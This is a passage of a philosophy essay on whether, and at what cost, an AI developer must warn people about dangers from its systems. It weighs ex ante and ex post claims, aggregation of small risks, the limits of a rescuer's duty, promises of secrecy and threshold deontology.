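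The islanders' unanimous vote seems the better guide, because the captain could not justify the extra wait to any of them. But if she follows it, she will sail for the nearer island knowing that if the fog lifted, she would turn round whatever she saw. A developer can face the same problem when it must decide whether to issue a warning before it knows whom the danger will harm. What it should do may depend on whether it considers each person's prospects or the losses of whoever turns out to be harmed.

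## What changes when billions share one small risk?

Philosophers call a claim based on someone's prospects an *ex ante* claim. It belongs to a particular person before anyone knows what will happen. Its strength is what she could lose, multiplied by the change in her chance of losing it:

*ex ante claim = loss × (her risk without the warning − her risk with it)*

In Case A the risk changes by 1 in 200, or about ten weeks of life for Ines. In Case B it changes by 1 in two million, or about ten minutes.

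The expected number of deaths the warning averts is the change in risk multiplied by eight billion people, or 40 million in Case A and 4,000 in Case B.

An *ex post* claim belongs to whoever would turn out to be harmed. We can describe its owner, perhaps as "the person who will die if there is no warning", but we can't yet name her. We discount her loss by how unlikely it is that there will be any such person:

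*ex post claim = loss × (chance that someone suffers it without the warning − chance with it)*

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) gives an example in which these measures give different results. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine. Exactly one of five other people will develop the disease, but nobody knows which, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest claim, because he will almost certainly die without the medicine and each of the others has only a one-in-five chance of falling ill. Ex post, one of the five is sure to die without protection, and that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's.

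### Four thousand deaths or eight billion

Risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in how those deaths are distributed. In a version of Case B with independent risks, everyone might have a separate one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction to something the system had put in the water. About 8,000 people would die without a warning, and about 4,000 with one. Neither figure is likely to be wrong by more than a few hundred, so the warning would almost surely save about 4,000 lives.

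In Case B itself, the risk is shared. The warning has a 1-in-two-million chance of saving all eight billion people, and otherwise it saves nobody.

Whether the risk is shared or independent makes no difference to anyone's ex ante claim, but it makes a great difference ex post. Curran mentions Steuwer's suggestion that we list the possible victims by rank instead of by name, as in "the 5,000th person to die". If the risks are independent, there will almost certainly be such a person if the developer keeps quiet and almost certainly not if it warns, so her claim has nearly the full strength of a claim to life. About 4,000 places on the list have claims like hers. If the risk is shared, the 5,000th person dies only if everyone does, so her claim is only one two-millionth as strong as a claim to life, and so are the other eight billion. The claims add up to 4,000 lives either way, so someone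 who adds up every loss has no reason to care whether the risk is shared.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares two ways of helping a thousand people, each of which raises every person's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. In the first, the people are all on a ship that may sink, so helping them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving anyone. In the second, they have a disease that kills some patients and spares others, so helping them has a better than 60% chance of saving at least one. Moreno thinks that even a follower of Taurek, who never adds up losses across people, has some reason to prefer helping the patients, because it is more likely to satisfy somebody's claim.

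This lets the number of people count indirectly, but only up to a point. Once a rescuer is nearly certain to save somebody, further lives add almost nothing to that reason. In the independent version of Case B, the reason to give a warning expected to save ten people would be nearly as strong as the reason to give one expected to save 4,000. If the risk is shared, the number of people doesn't strengthen the reason at all. Moreno thinks that extinction and badly aligned AI are shared risks, so a strict non-aggregationist would give priority to preventing them only when the chance of success is high enough.

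### Ten patients against eight billion

Now suppose the warning would delay a treatment, and ten patients whose names the developer knows would certainly die because of the delay. If the developer keeps quiet, the patients will live unless the wider danger kills them.

In Case A, each patient has a claim to a 99% chance of survival, since silence would leave her exposed to the same 1% risk as everyone else. That is 198 times as strong as Ines's claim to a half-point reduction. In Case B, a patient's claim is about two million times as strong as Ines's. Whether the developer should warn depends on which view we accept:

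| View | Case A | Case B | Case B with independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (add up every claim) | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Pairwise comparison, ex ante | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |
| Pairwise comparison, ex post | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Tie; warn if numbers break ties (disputed) |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Warn (disputed) | Keep quiet (disputed) | Keep quiet (disputed) |
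| Limited aggregation, ex post | Warn (disputed) | Keep quiet (disputed) | Warn |

Pairwise comparison gives the same dreadful result in Case A as it did when Vera's treatment was at stake, and would even with only one patient.

Limited aggregation can avoid this if a 1-in-200 chance of death is relevant to a certain death. On Voorhoeve's test, it is relevant if you could permissibly refuse to run such a risk to save a stranger. Most people would probably say you could, in which case 40 million expected deaths easily outweigh ten. But it is much harder to justify refusing a 1-in-two-million risk. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites a figure of roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. So the warning in Case B does about as much for each person's safety as avoiding five car trips, and nobody could decently let a stranger die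 for that.

### A philanthropist's choice

Case B scales up the main example from the paper in which Curran describes the late train. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI security research to protect a country of a hundred million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and his donation would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save fifty lives, forty more than the treatment.

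Curran uses the example against longtermism, the view that we should focus on improving the very far future because so many people may live in it. She grants that this focus might do the most good in expectation, but argues that anyone who rejects or limits aggregation must still conclude that Arthur should treat the patients, whether they measure claims ex ante or ex post.

If Arthur compares ex ante claims one against one, the patients obviously have the stronger claims. To reach a different answer by limited aggregation, he would have to treat each citizen's tiny risk as relevant to a patient's certain death. Curran thinks this repeats the mistakes that led people to limit aggregation. Nobody will experience the sum of a hundred million small changes in prospects, and it seems disrespectful to weigh such changes against the life of someone who is about to die.

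Curran also applies Voorhoeve's test. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road, and nobody else is near. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car he can't see will kill him, but he must surely cross. So a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a large one. Curran notes that people may judge differently if they imagine entering a lottery with a small chance of death to save the child. She isn't sure she shares that intuition, and she trusts people's judgments about everyday risks more.

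Because the risk is shared, either nobody dies or a hundred million people do. No possible outcome has exactly fifty deaths, so measuring claims ex post does not favour the research on the ground that fifty deaths outweigh ten. Each citizen's claim to life is therefore discounted by 99.99995%, which makes it far weaker than a patient's claim when the two are compared one against one.

Curran thinks that limited aggregation can't justify the research here either. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was leaving them to die because about fifty other people would otherwise die. But they aren't, and he is almost certain that treating the patients won't lead to anyone else's death, so he can't give them that reason. She adds that mathematical expectations have no moral importance in themselves, and matter only when they track what we can actually expect to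 happen and therefore how we can justify what we do.

This appeal to what Arthur can expect isn't enough by itself. Suppose a helicopter pilot can either save one sailor for certain or take a 40% chance of saving a thousand on a sinking ship. She will probably save nobody if she flies to the ship, but surely she should go. A 40% chance of survival for each person on the ship is plainly relevant when weighed against the lone sailor's certain death, even if she can't tell the sailor that she expects to save anyone else.

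Case A is in between. The warning has a 99.5% chance of saving nobody, so Curran's remarks about justification seem to rule out letting the billions outweigh the patients. Yet if Harry had a 1-in-200 chance of being killed on the road, he could probably stay where he was, which suggests claims of this size are relevant. The helicopter case is a reason to trust Voorhoeve's test here and conclude that the developer should warn. In Case B the test favours keeping quiet, and Curran's argument is much stronger.

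### How much can the warning change?

One objection to Curran's argument is that many catastrophes are far more likely than one in a million. She replies that the claims are weak because we can reduce the risk so little, however large it was to begin with. Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a warning would reduce that to 29.99995%. Each person's claim to the warning would then be exactly as strong as in Case B.

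The strength of people's claim to be warned depends on what they could do with the warning, so even a terrifying danger doesn't guarantee a strong claim. If nothing could reduce the 30% risk, they might still want to know about it so that they could spend their time differently, but that would be a different and weaker claim than a claim to be saved.

This also limits how far Curran's argument applies to developers. Arthur's donation achieves little for each person because, as Curran says, we have little control over the far future. A developer that warns people about a system running today may have much more influence, especially if others can have the system shut down. Her argument counts only against warnings that barely change the risk, as in Case B.

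Curran allows for two exceptions. Some ways of helping future people, such as leaving money in trust, may be fairly reliable. When people already face a large risk, we might also give their claims extra weight because they are badly off in expectation. So someone facing the 30% risk might have a somewhat stronger claim than someone in Case B, even though the warning does equally little for both.

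Kowalczyk suggested another objection to her. Perhaps we should decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. Each citizen has a claim not to die, which is certainly relevant to a patient's claim not to die. Once we accept the citizens' claims as relevant, we can discount them and add them up to get fifty lives against ten.

Curran answers with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander and kill him. If we judged relevance before discounting the harm for its low probability, we would compare the passengers' convenience with a death, and the convenience wouldn't count. We could then never impose even the slightest risk of death on anyone for the sake of lesser benefits.

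Even so, Curran doesn't claim that we should ignore catastrophic risks. She says that some readers will take her argument as a reason to doubt longtermism and others as a reason to accept aggregation. She still believes that a plausible moral theory must not require us to let the train run over the man, and must at least allow us to work on preventing catastrophes. But she also considers the gloomier possibility that no theory consistently does both.

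### When nobody knows who the patients are

The developer knew the names of the ten patients. On an ex ante view this matters enormously, and *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015), the best-known defence of such views, explains why. Francis presents a case of the kind Frick discusses, in which we can vaccinate a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease. Each child has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from the vaccine. If the disease is bad enough, every child has better prospects with the vaccine, so it seems we should give it to all of them. Yet we can be almost certain that some will die, and an ex post view seems to forbid the programme because of their claims.

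Ex post theorists can reply that the children who die were never really better off being vaccinated, or that people who stand to gain from a package of benefits and risks withdraw their claims against the risks. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, develops a version of the second reply. He thinks that some cases call for the ex ante approach because people whose claims might conflict have a duty to waive them for one another's sake, and that modeling risk the same way in every case is a mistake.

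The vaccine example has an awkward parallel in Case B. Suppose the ten patients haven't fallen ill yet, and everyone on earth is equally likely to be one of them. Delaying the treatment adds 1 in 800 million to each person's risk of death, while the warning reduces it by 1 in 2 million, 400 times as much. The warning improves everyone's prospects, so nobody has an ex ante claim against it, and the developer must warn even on the strictest pairwise comparison.

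On an ex post view, it makes no difference that nobody knows who the ten people are. They will still die because of the delay, and the warning will almost certainly save nobody. On Curran's way of discounting claims, the developer would have to keep quiet even though everyone alive has reason to want the warning. She admits that ex post views conflict with the principle that we should do what gives everyone better prospects, which she calls extremely plausible. This conflict is a strong reason to reject those views, and it applies to real warnings, because a developer will rarely know who would die from a delay.

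But if the developer then learns the ten names, an ex ante view that relies on pairwise comparison implies that the developer should keep quiet after all. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about personal identity as morally important. He proposes a combined view that takes account of both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

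Francis gives a starker example of the same problem. A lottery will pick eight hundred of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those eight hundred or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is plainly wrong. If a one-in-a-million chance of death is too small to count against a lost hand, the view would even require us to save Ted's hand rather than the lives of a trillion unknown people picked from a quintillion.

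Frick, aware of the problem, holds that people's complaints are only one part of morality and that we also have reason to promote well-being, which can decide the case in favour of the larger number. Francis replies that this only postpones the difficulty. If we may add up well-being without restriction, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. If there are restrictions, Frick needs an account of limited aggregation under risk, which the ex ante view was supposed to provide. Steuwer, by contrast, thinks saving Ted is defensible when the lottery is truly random. Steuwer has also argued that attempts to build limited aggregation from ex post claims face a dilemma, and that the ex post version is still far from well defined.

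Steuwer's view about Ted is hard to accept when eight hundred people are certain to die. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) seems closer to the truth. It argues that the ex ante approach captures many, but perhaps not all, of our intuitions about whether to help the greater number or those most at risk, and that it may be only part of an ethics of risk.

### Horton's argument from risk

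Horton thinks that risk makes every form of limited aggregation untenable. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020), he argues that any adequate theory that lets enough cases of paralysis outweigh a death must also let enough migraines outweigh one.

Francis illustrates part of the argument with a case in which someone will kill one Californian, chosen at random, unless we stop him. If we stop him, everyone in Texas will get a migraine. Each Californian's chance of death is so small that the migraines still count, so on an ex ante view we should let him kill if that prevents enough migraines. Horton finds it bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of migraines but not do the same for an unknown person.

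The same thing can happen in the case of the developer whose assistant was about to shut down a clinic's ventilators. There, the five people at risk were patients in a known clinic, and no number of lost minutes could excuse silence. Suppose instead that the fault will kill five of the assistant's 500 million users, and nobody can tell which. The alert still takes a minute of each user's time. Each user has a 1-in-100-million chance of being one of the five, so the alert saves a user with forty years to live only about eight seconds of waking life on average. Every user therefore has better prospects if the developer keeps quiet.

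Francis defends this difference between known and unknown victims. A person who will certainly die unless we help has a strong complaint if we don't, and nobody has such a complaint when the risk is spread thinly. We also seem to accept the difference in practice. Francis roughly estimates that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet few of us think it obvious that airlines must do without the systems. Stopping production would seem much more urgent if it leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year.

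That answers the charge of bizarreness reasonably well, but repeated decisions raise another problem. Suppose a developer could take 10,000 precautions, each of which would cut everyone's risk by 1 in two million but delay treatment for one known patient, who would die. On Voorhoeve's test, a developer considering each precaution separately should take none of them, because the benefit to each person is too small to be relevant to a patient's death. But if the developer considers the same precautions as a single package, they would cut everyone's risk by 1 in 200, and it should take them all, even though the same patients would die.

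Wu (2021) argues in *Aggregation and Reductio* that risk isn't the source of Horton's results, because similar arguments work without it. He thinks the results show a conflict between limited aggregation and certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that those principles are mistaken. Even if Wu is right, a developer still has to decide whether to judge its precautions separately or together. It should probably judge them together, because judging them separately would allow it to refuse every small step towards a large improvement in everyone's safety.

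### Can a tiny chance of death count?

Francis accepts limited aggregation but rejects Curran's conclusion about catastrophes. The main argument for this starts from the New York lottery:

1. We should save the eight hundred New Yorkers rather than Ted, so each New Yorker's small chance of death must be relevant to his certain death.
2. Whether a person's claim is relevant can't depend on how many others are on her side. So a New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if she were the only one in the lottery.
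3. For the same reason, it would be just as relevant if the risk were shared and either all eight million New Yorkers died or none did.
4. So even a small, shared risk of death is relevant to a certain death.

This argument is meant to settle a case in which there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, and a hundred Texans face certain death. Francis would have us protect the New Yorkers, which saves eight hundred lives in expectation.

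An ex post theorist can resist the argument by saying that the New Yorkers have strong claims in the original lottery only because eight hundred of them are sure to die. Francis replies with another lottery, in which ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million tickets, and whoever holds the winning number dies. We can either stop the lottery or save ninety-nine million other people from a broken finger. On an ex post view, the fingers don't count, because somebody will almost certainly die. But if only Bill held a ticket, we could surely prevent the broken fingers instead, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's own danger is the same in both cases. The ex post theorist must therefore accept either that his claim gets stronger because other people hold tickets, or that there is a strong claim that belongs to no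 one in particular.

Francis thinks neither is compatible with the separateness of persons, the idea that people's losses don't merge into one larger loss. Ex post theorists could accept that a claim's relevance depends on other people's claims, but then they would need a new answer to the objection that a million people's claims to avoid a headache are together stronger than one person's claim to life.

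Curran's flight path case still needs an explanation, because Francis judges a claim's relevance by the size of the harm before discounting it for probability. Francis separates a claim's ability to count alongside stronger claims from its power to exclude weaker ones. The islander's claim counts because he could lose his life, but its power to exclude other claims and its weight in the total depend on the tiny probability of his death. So his claim doesn't stop the passengers' convenience from counting, and the flights can go ahead.

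The strength of people's claims can also depend on how we describe the people at risk. Francis imagines that Superman will certainly die of a virus, and that he is equally likely to be Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could give Superman one full-strength claim or give each of the two men a claim half as strong. Francis suggests choosing descriptions that match people's own assessments of their risks, but only for cases where they know as much as the person deciding. A duty to warn arises because the developer knows more than the people at risk, so the natural solution is to use the assessments they would make if the developer told them what it knew. In Case B, every description gives the same result because the danger would kill everyone.

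Francis's view is the most promising defence of warning in Case B. It lets the 4,000 expected deaths outweigh the ten patients without letting lost minutes outweigh a patient who will certainly die. But it has to give up Voorhoeve's test. Harry isn't permitted to refuse to cross the road, yet on Francis's view a risk as small as his counts when billions of people share it. Francis would say that letting a patient die for this reason isn't disrespectful, since the others might die too, not just get headaches. That seems right when each person's chance of dying is one in ten thousand, but less clearly right when it is one in two million.

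The view also sets a very low bar for warning. Even with ten patients' lives weighing against a warning, the developer would have to give one if it cut everyone's risk by more than 1 in 800 million. No developer can detect a change that small.

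## Must a developer bear more as more people are at risk?

Ten dying patients would be a good reason for a developer to hesitate. More often, a developer hesitates because it would lose money or its lead over competitors. If the duty to warn is overwhelming, the developer should have to accept a greater loss the more people it can warn. This claim is easier to judge for a single rescuer, so that case comes before companies.

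### How far must Hana go?

In a hypothetical case, a hiker named Hana sees a dam begin to crack. Everyone in the valley below will die unless she warns them. She is safe where she is, but she would have to cross an icy slope to reach the nearest telephone. How great a risk of falling to her death must she accept to warn them?

According to *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, people generally agree that the cost to a rescuer must be significantly less than what the victim would lose, but it is hard to be more precise. Suppose that if one person is in the valley, Hana must accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. This is the duty's ceiling, the greatest cost it can require. There are three simple models of what happens to the ceiling when more people are in the valley:

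- A fixed ceiling stays where it is.
- A proportional ceiling doubles whenever the number of people doubles.
- A levelling ceiling rises almost in proportion at first and then flattens out. In the table it is *n*/(*n* + 99) × 1/10 for *n* people, so it gets ever closer to 1 in 10 but never reaches it.

| People who will die without a warning | Fixed ceiling | Proportional ceiling | Levelling ceiling |
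|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 208 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | certain death | about 1 in 11 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1,000 | certain death | almost 1 in 10 |

For the last row, imagine that the flood would set off a disaster that killed everyone but Hana.

Strict pairwise comparison implies a fixed limit on how much a person must bear for others, since each person in the valley loses the same amount however many others would die. So Hana may stay where she is rather than accept a 1-in-900 risk for eight billion people.

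The result is even stranger when each person has less at stake. If the ceiling shrinks in proportion to what each person stands to gain, a bystander would have to accept a risk of up to 1 in 200,000 to give the warning in Case A, but only 1 in two billion in Case B. By the figure Francis cites for American roads, the risk in Case B is a two-hundredth of the risk of one car trip, even though the warning is expected to save 4,000 lives.

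Under a proportional ceiling, Hana may give her own life at most the weight of a thousand strangers' lives. With a thousand people in the valley, she has to cross even if it is sure to kill her. With eight billion, the ceiling is eight million times as high as the sacrifice of her life, so the duty is overwhelming if any duty is.

With a levelling ceiling, the number of people at risk affects how much Hana must bear, but she never has to give up everything. The ceiling limits what other people can demand of her, not how much their deaths matter, so it doesn't treat additional lives as worth very little, even though it hardly changes between a thousand people and eight billion. If she could save either a thousand people or eight billion at the same risk to herself, she might still have to save the eight billion.

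### Reasons to go and permission to stay

The philosopher Theron Pummer explains why there is a ceiling at all. He distinguishes two kinds of reasons, according to a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A requiring reason helps make an act required, while a permitting reason helps make an act permissible without helping to make it required. The fact that someone will drown is a requiring reason for Hana to cross the slope, and the fact that she might fall is a permitting reason to stay. Her danger doesn't make crossing a mistake, and if she crosses when she could have refused, she has done something heroic.

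Pummer also argues that it is wrong to save a smaller number of strangers instead of a larger one. It doesn't strictly follow that Hana must risk more for more people, because the extra lives might determine whom she should save without increasing what she must sacrifice, as with Kamm's tie-breaker. But if her duty depends on whether the requiring reasons outweigh her permitting reason, it would be odd if extra lives never changed whether she had a duty, since the slope is no more dangerous to her when more people are in the valley.

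This leaves open whether the ceiling on what Hana can be required to bear ever stops rising. If each further life adds an equally strong requiring reason, and her wish not to die has limited strength as a permitting reason, she could be required to die if enough people were at risk. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to hold either that further lives add less and less to what she can be required to do, or that nothing can outweigh her permission to stay alive.

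Weighing reasons in this way also helps when saving more people means taking a greater risk. Suppose Hana can go to one telephone and call a hut with one person in it, at a 1-in-6 risk of death, or go to another and call a village of a thousand, at a 1-in-5 risk. Both risks are above the levelling ceiling, so she may stay at home. But if she is willing to go at all, calling the village instead of the hut adds only 1 in 30 to her risk, and she could be required to accept an added risk of about 1 in 11 to save 999 more people. So she may stay at home or call the village, but she may not call only the hut.

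That sounds paradoxical, because calling the hut is braver and does more good than staying at home. But an act can be wrong and still deserve more praise than a permissible one. Similarly, a developer could be wrong to warn only a few favoured customers when a public warning would hardly add to its losses, and still deserve more praise than one that warns nobody.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summary, what people have already lost by helping others, or will lose later, can strengthen their permission to refuse. If Hana had lost three fingers to frostbite in an earlier rescue, she would be allowed to refuse more this time. A developer that has issued several expensive warnings might argue the same, but it can hardly count them as helping others if it keeps having to give them because it keeps building dangerous systems.

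### If crossing would certainly kill her

Suppose the slope would kill Hana, but only after she had made the call. On a strict pairwise view, she may refuse no matter how many people are in the valley, because she would lose her life, which is as much as any one of them would lose.

In *The Realm of Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) noticed that people become nervous about such views when the numbers reach "Billions!" She suspected they felt that someone who could save so many ought to volunteer her life. Thomson asked why the same would not hold for saving five people, or two, or one, and left the question open.

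Her question is awkward only for someone who thinks that numbers cannot affect what a person must sacrifice. Anyone else can answer that Hana doesn't have to give up her life to save one person but does to save eight billion, even if nobody can say exactly at what number the duty begins. Some deontologists, who believe that certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, accept something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls it plausible that a permission to put oneself first no longer holds when the consequences of using it would be awful enough.

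If Hana stayed put, many people would find it hard to condemn her. This may be because they think she was allowed to stay, or only because they can imagine being just as frightened. Thomson distinguished whether someone is at fault from what they ought to have done. In her example, a father thinks hard about how to treat his baby's fever and honestly concludes that he should starve the baby, who then dies. He may not be at fault, but he still ought to have fed the baby. Terror is a different excuse from ignorance, but it could also clear Hana of fault even if she ought not to have stayed.

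It is very hard to believe that Hana would do nothing wrong by letting eight billion people die, and harder still when she faces only a 1-in-900 risk. The fixed ceiling is therefore untenable, even if no one is ever morally required to give up their life. A developer seldom has to settle whether such a sacrifice can be required, because publishing a warning doesn't normally kill any of its staff. For most founders, even losing a fortune would surely be less bad than a 1-in-10 chance of death.

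### Whose loss is it?

Hana may put herself first because the life she would lose is her own. A company has no life to lead and does not feel its losses. A developer's losses fall on its founder, employees and shareholders, so any agent-relative permission must belong to them.

A person's permission to give extra weight to her own interests doesn't pass to a third party, as Parfit argued against Taurek. The chief executive may give extra weight to her own career, but not to the job of Tom, the engineer, merely because Tom may do so himself. His loss counts, but she has to weigh it impartially against Ines's danger. She may also have special duties to staff and investors. These would give her reasons to protect their jobs and money by ordinary means, but would be very unlikely to oblige her to hide a deadly danger.

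The employees and shareholders could answer that they are the developer, so if they all voted to keep quiet, each would be using his own permission. This is a fair point, but each person's permission would then cover only that person's share of the loss.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that when several rescuers are present, the duty falls first on the group, which must divide it fairly among its members. Each member owes only his own share, but if others refuse to do theirs, he has a reason, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, to do more. If a duty to warn could require each of two million shareholders to give up $1,000, it could require them to bear a loss of $2 billion together. So even if there is a fixed limit on what each person must bear, a large company may have to bear far more than a lone bystander, because more people share the loss. Fair division would also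 help Tom, since the shareholders could compensate him for losing his job.

However, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* traces the duty to a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. A developer never encounters most of the eight billion people in Case A, so on this account its duty to them must come from something else, most obviously from having created the danger.

Thomson imagined a surgeon who has poisoned five patients to inherit their money and now repents. He needs organs to save them, and could take them from a healthy young man. Thomson thought that people are under far more moral pressure to keep themselves from having killed five people than to keep someone else from having done so. So if Hana had cracked the dam herself, a 1-in-1,000 ceiling would be much too low. The surgeon must give up more of what is his because he caused the danger, but that gives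 him no right to take the young man's organs.

### Promises to keep quiet

A developer may also have promised someone to say nothing. Suppose it learned of the danger from Petra, who will lose her small software firm if the fault becomes public. Or suppose it learned from Yusuf, who works for a brutal government that will kill him if it discovers that he talked. In either case, the developer promised secrecy in the same words.

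Thomson held that claims created by promises are no stricter or weaker than other claims. She used "claim" to mean a right that one person holds against another. How strict a claim is depends on how much worse off its holder would be if the other person violated it. A kick in the shin normally hurts a little, but it might kill someone with a rare disease, and his claim not to be kicked is then as strict as his claim not to be killed. In the same way, Yusuf's claim to secrecy is far stricter than Petra's.

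The developer should first look for a way to avoid breaking its promise. Thomson thought that even a large gain does not justify infringing a claim if the same gain is possible without infringing it. So the developer should ask Petra to release it from the promise, or describe the danger without revealing where it learned of it. If neither is possible and it has to break the promise, it should compensate her afterwards.

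Suppose the developer can't warn anyone without exposing Yusuf. Deontologists call a rule against such acts a constraint, and absolutists keep their constraints whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies literally in Case A.

Most people would prefer threshold deontology, the view that a constraint may be broken when enough is at stake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a threshold deontologist may forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. Some threshold deontologists use one fixed threshold for every constraint. Others use a sliding scale, on which worse wrongs have higher thresholds, so the threshold for stepping on a baby is much higher than the one for stepping on a snail. A sliding scale suits promises better. The developer could break its promise to Petra to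 save a few lives, but could expose Yusuf only to save a great many.

### Why a thousand lives and not nine hundred?

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are arbitrary. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes his complaint that deontologists add them in desperation to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them. It is hard to see why torture should become permissible at a thousand lives instead of nine hundred or two thousand.

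A threshold also has odd results just below it. Suppose a promise of secrecy no longer binds a developer once a thousand lives are at risk, and 999 of its customers are in danger. The developer could free itself to warn them by selling the product to one more person.

The developer shouldn't be able to reach the threshold by putting an extra customer in danger. It would save her only from a danger it had created, so the plan as a whole would still save just 999 people. Someone who defends a threshold can give this answer without explaining where the threshold is.

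The usual explanation is that the threshold has no exact location. No single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, yet heaps exist. But vagueness can't solve every puzzle built from small steps. *Sorites On What Matters* (2022) argues that certain arguments in population ethics, which proceed by slight changes in quality of life, shouldn't be treated as puzzles about heaps. Similarly, vagueness may explain why nobody can name the number of lives that overrides a promise, but it doesn't explain why lives that counted for nothing below the threshold should decide everything above it.

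A better answer is that the lives count from the beginning but must outweigh the constraint. This removes the sudden change, but it makes the view look less like deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a sliding scale may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism (the view that only results matter) that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. In a thesis, Cook defends this moderate deontology against the charges that it is arbitrary and that it is really a kind of pluralism. A deontologist who gets the right verdicts about Petra and Yusuf perhaps need not worry much about whether the view counts as deontology.

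The exact threshold will seldom matter to a developer. Nobody who accepts thresholds would keep Petra's business secret if eight billion people would die as a result. How to count lives that are only at risk matters more, and deontologists have only recently begun to study this. Suppose it would take 10,000 lives to justify exposing Yusuf to certain death. Case B passes this threshold if we count the eight billion people who might die, but not if we count the 4,000 lives the warning is expected to save. Counting expected lives seems better, because otherwise even a one-in-a-trillion danger to everybody would cancel every promise of secrecy.

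### One person who would gain enough

Thomson accepted that a large enough gain to others can justify infringing someone's claim, but she didn't think that many people's gains could be added together to make it large enough. Her High-Threshold Thesis requires that at least one person would gain so much that his gain alone would justify the act. You may kick a man in the shin to save a life, but not to give a small satisfaction to each of a million people. You also may not kill him to save billions, since you may not kill him to save one. Even if he ought to volunteer his life, nobody else may take it. Similarly, Thomson thought that many people who don't give blood ought to, but nobody may take it from them by force.

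Thomson's thesis is narrower than Taurek's view, because she allowed that numbers arguably count when a rescuer is only choosing whom to help. She knew that many readers would reject her thesis, and none of her later arguments depend on it.

Thomson's thesis protects Yusuf completely, because he would die if exposed and no one person could gain enough to justify that. Petra's case is closer. Thomson measures a chance in the same way as an ex ante claim is measured, so the warning in Case A is again worth about ten weeks of life to Ines. It is worth the same to Petra if she would otherwise live as long as Ines. If losing her firm is as bad for her as losing eleven weeks of life, the broken promise leaves her only one week worse off overall. Ines's ten weeks might well justify that.

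In Case B the warning is worth only about ten minutes to each person at risk. If breaking the promise would give Petra even one miserable afternoon, the developer has to keep it, and 4,000 people can be expected to die. That conclusion is as hard to believe as the fixed ceiling, for the same reason.

Thomson's account may still allow the developer to warn in Case B, because she denied that people in danger have a claim to be saved, even when it would be monstrous not to help them. If they did, she argued, a patient who needed a kidney to live would have a stricter claim on a surgeon than a healthy man has to keep his spare kidney. But everyone does have a claim not to be killed. Thomson described a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hit either Lewis or Michael, so he will infringe someone's claim whatever he does. If more people were in his way, all with equally strict claims, she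 thought he should presumably infringe as few claims as possible.

A developer whose own system is about to kill people looks more like this driver than like Hana. If the developer keeps Petra's secret, its system may infringe eight billion claims on its behalf, and even Thomson thought the numbers count in that kind of conflict. The surgeon who poisoned his patients shows that this reasoning has limits, because he will have killed five people if he does nothing, and he still must not cut up the young man to save them. But he would surely be allowed to break a promise to get them an antidote.

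## Is a danger to everyone different in kind from a danger to one person?

To speak of eight billion claims is to assume that the developer owes something to each person separately. The developer might instead have a single duty, to the public or to humanity, that arises only when a danger is general enough. A duty to warn the world would then differ in kind, not just in size, from a duty to warn one customer.

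### One duty or eight billion?

A directed duty is one that you owe to someone in particular, whom you wrong if you breach it. If you borrow Marta's ladder and never return it, you wrong her, and only she can release you from the duty to return it. Other duties aren't owed to anyone in particular. Someone with plenty of money should probably give some of it away, but no particular hungry person can demand it from him. *Taurek's Three Arguments* describes an old distinction between justice, which respects people's rights, and charity, which responds to their needs. Justice mostly forbids us to harm people. It requires us to help only those with a special relationship to us, such as our children or people we have made promises to, so helping strangers is normally a matter of charity.

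On this division, a bystander's duty to warn is a matter of charity, one she perhaps owes to nobody in particular. The developer's duty is different because its own system is the danger. If the system kills Ines, the developer has either killed her or failed to take the care it owed her, and both are matters of justice. So Ines seems to have a right to know about the danger.

Suppose people can avoid the danger if they know about it, and the developer publishes its warning only in English and Mandarin. A fisherman who reads neither language dies. He had a complaint against the developer, whereas a man in Leeds who read the warning has none. If the developer had only one duty, to the public, we could say that it had partly done its duty, but we couldn't say whom it had wronged. The man in Leeds might also say that he would rather not know, but that wouldn't release the developer from warning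 the fisherman.

The developer therefore seems to have billions of duties, each of the same kind as a duty to one person, even though one well-translated warning could fulfil them all.

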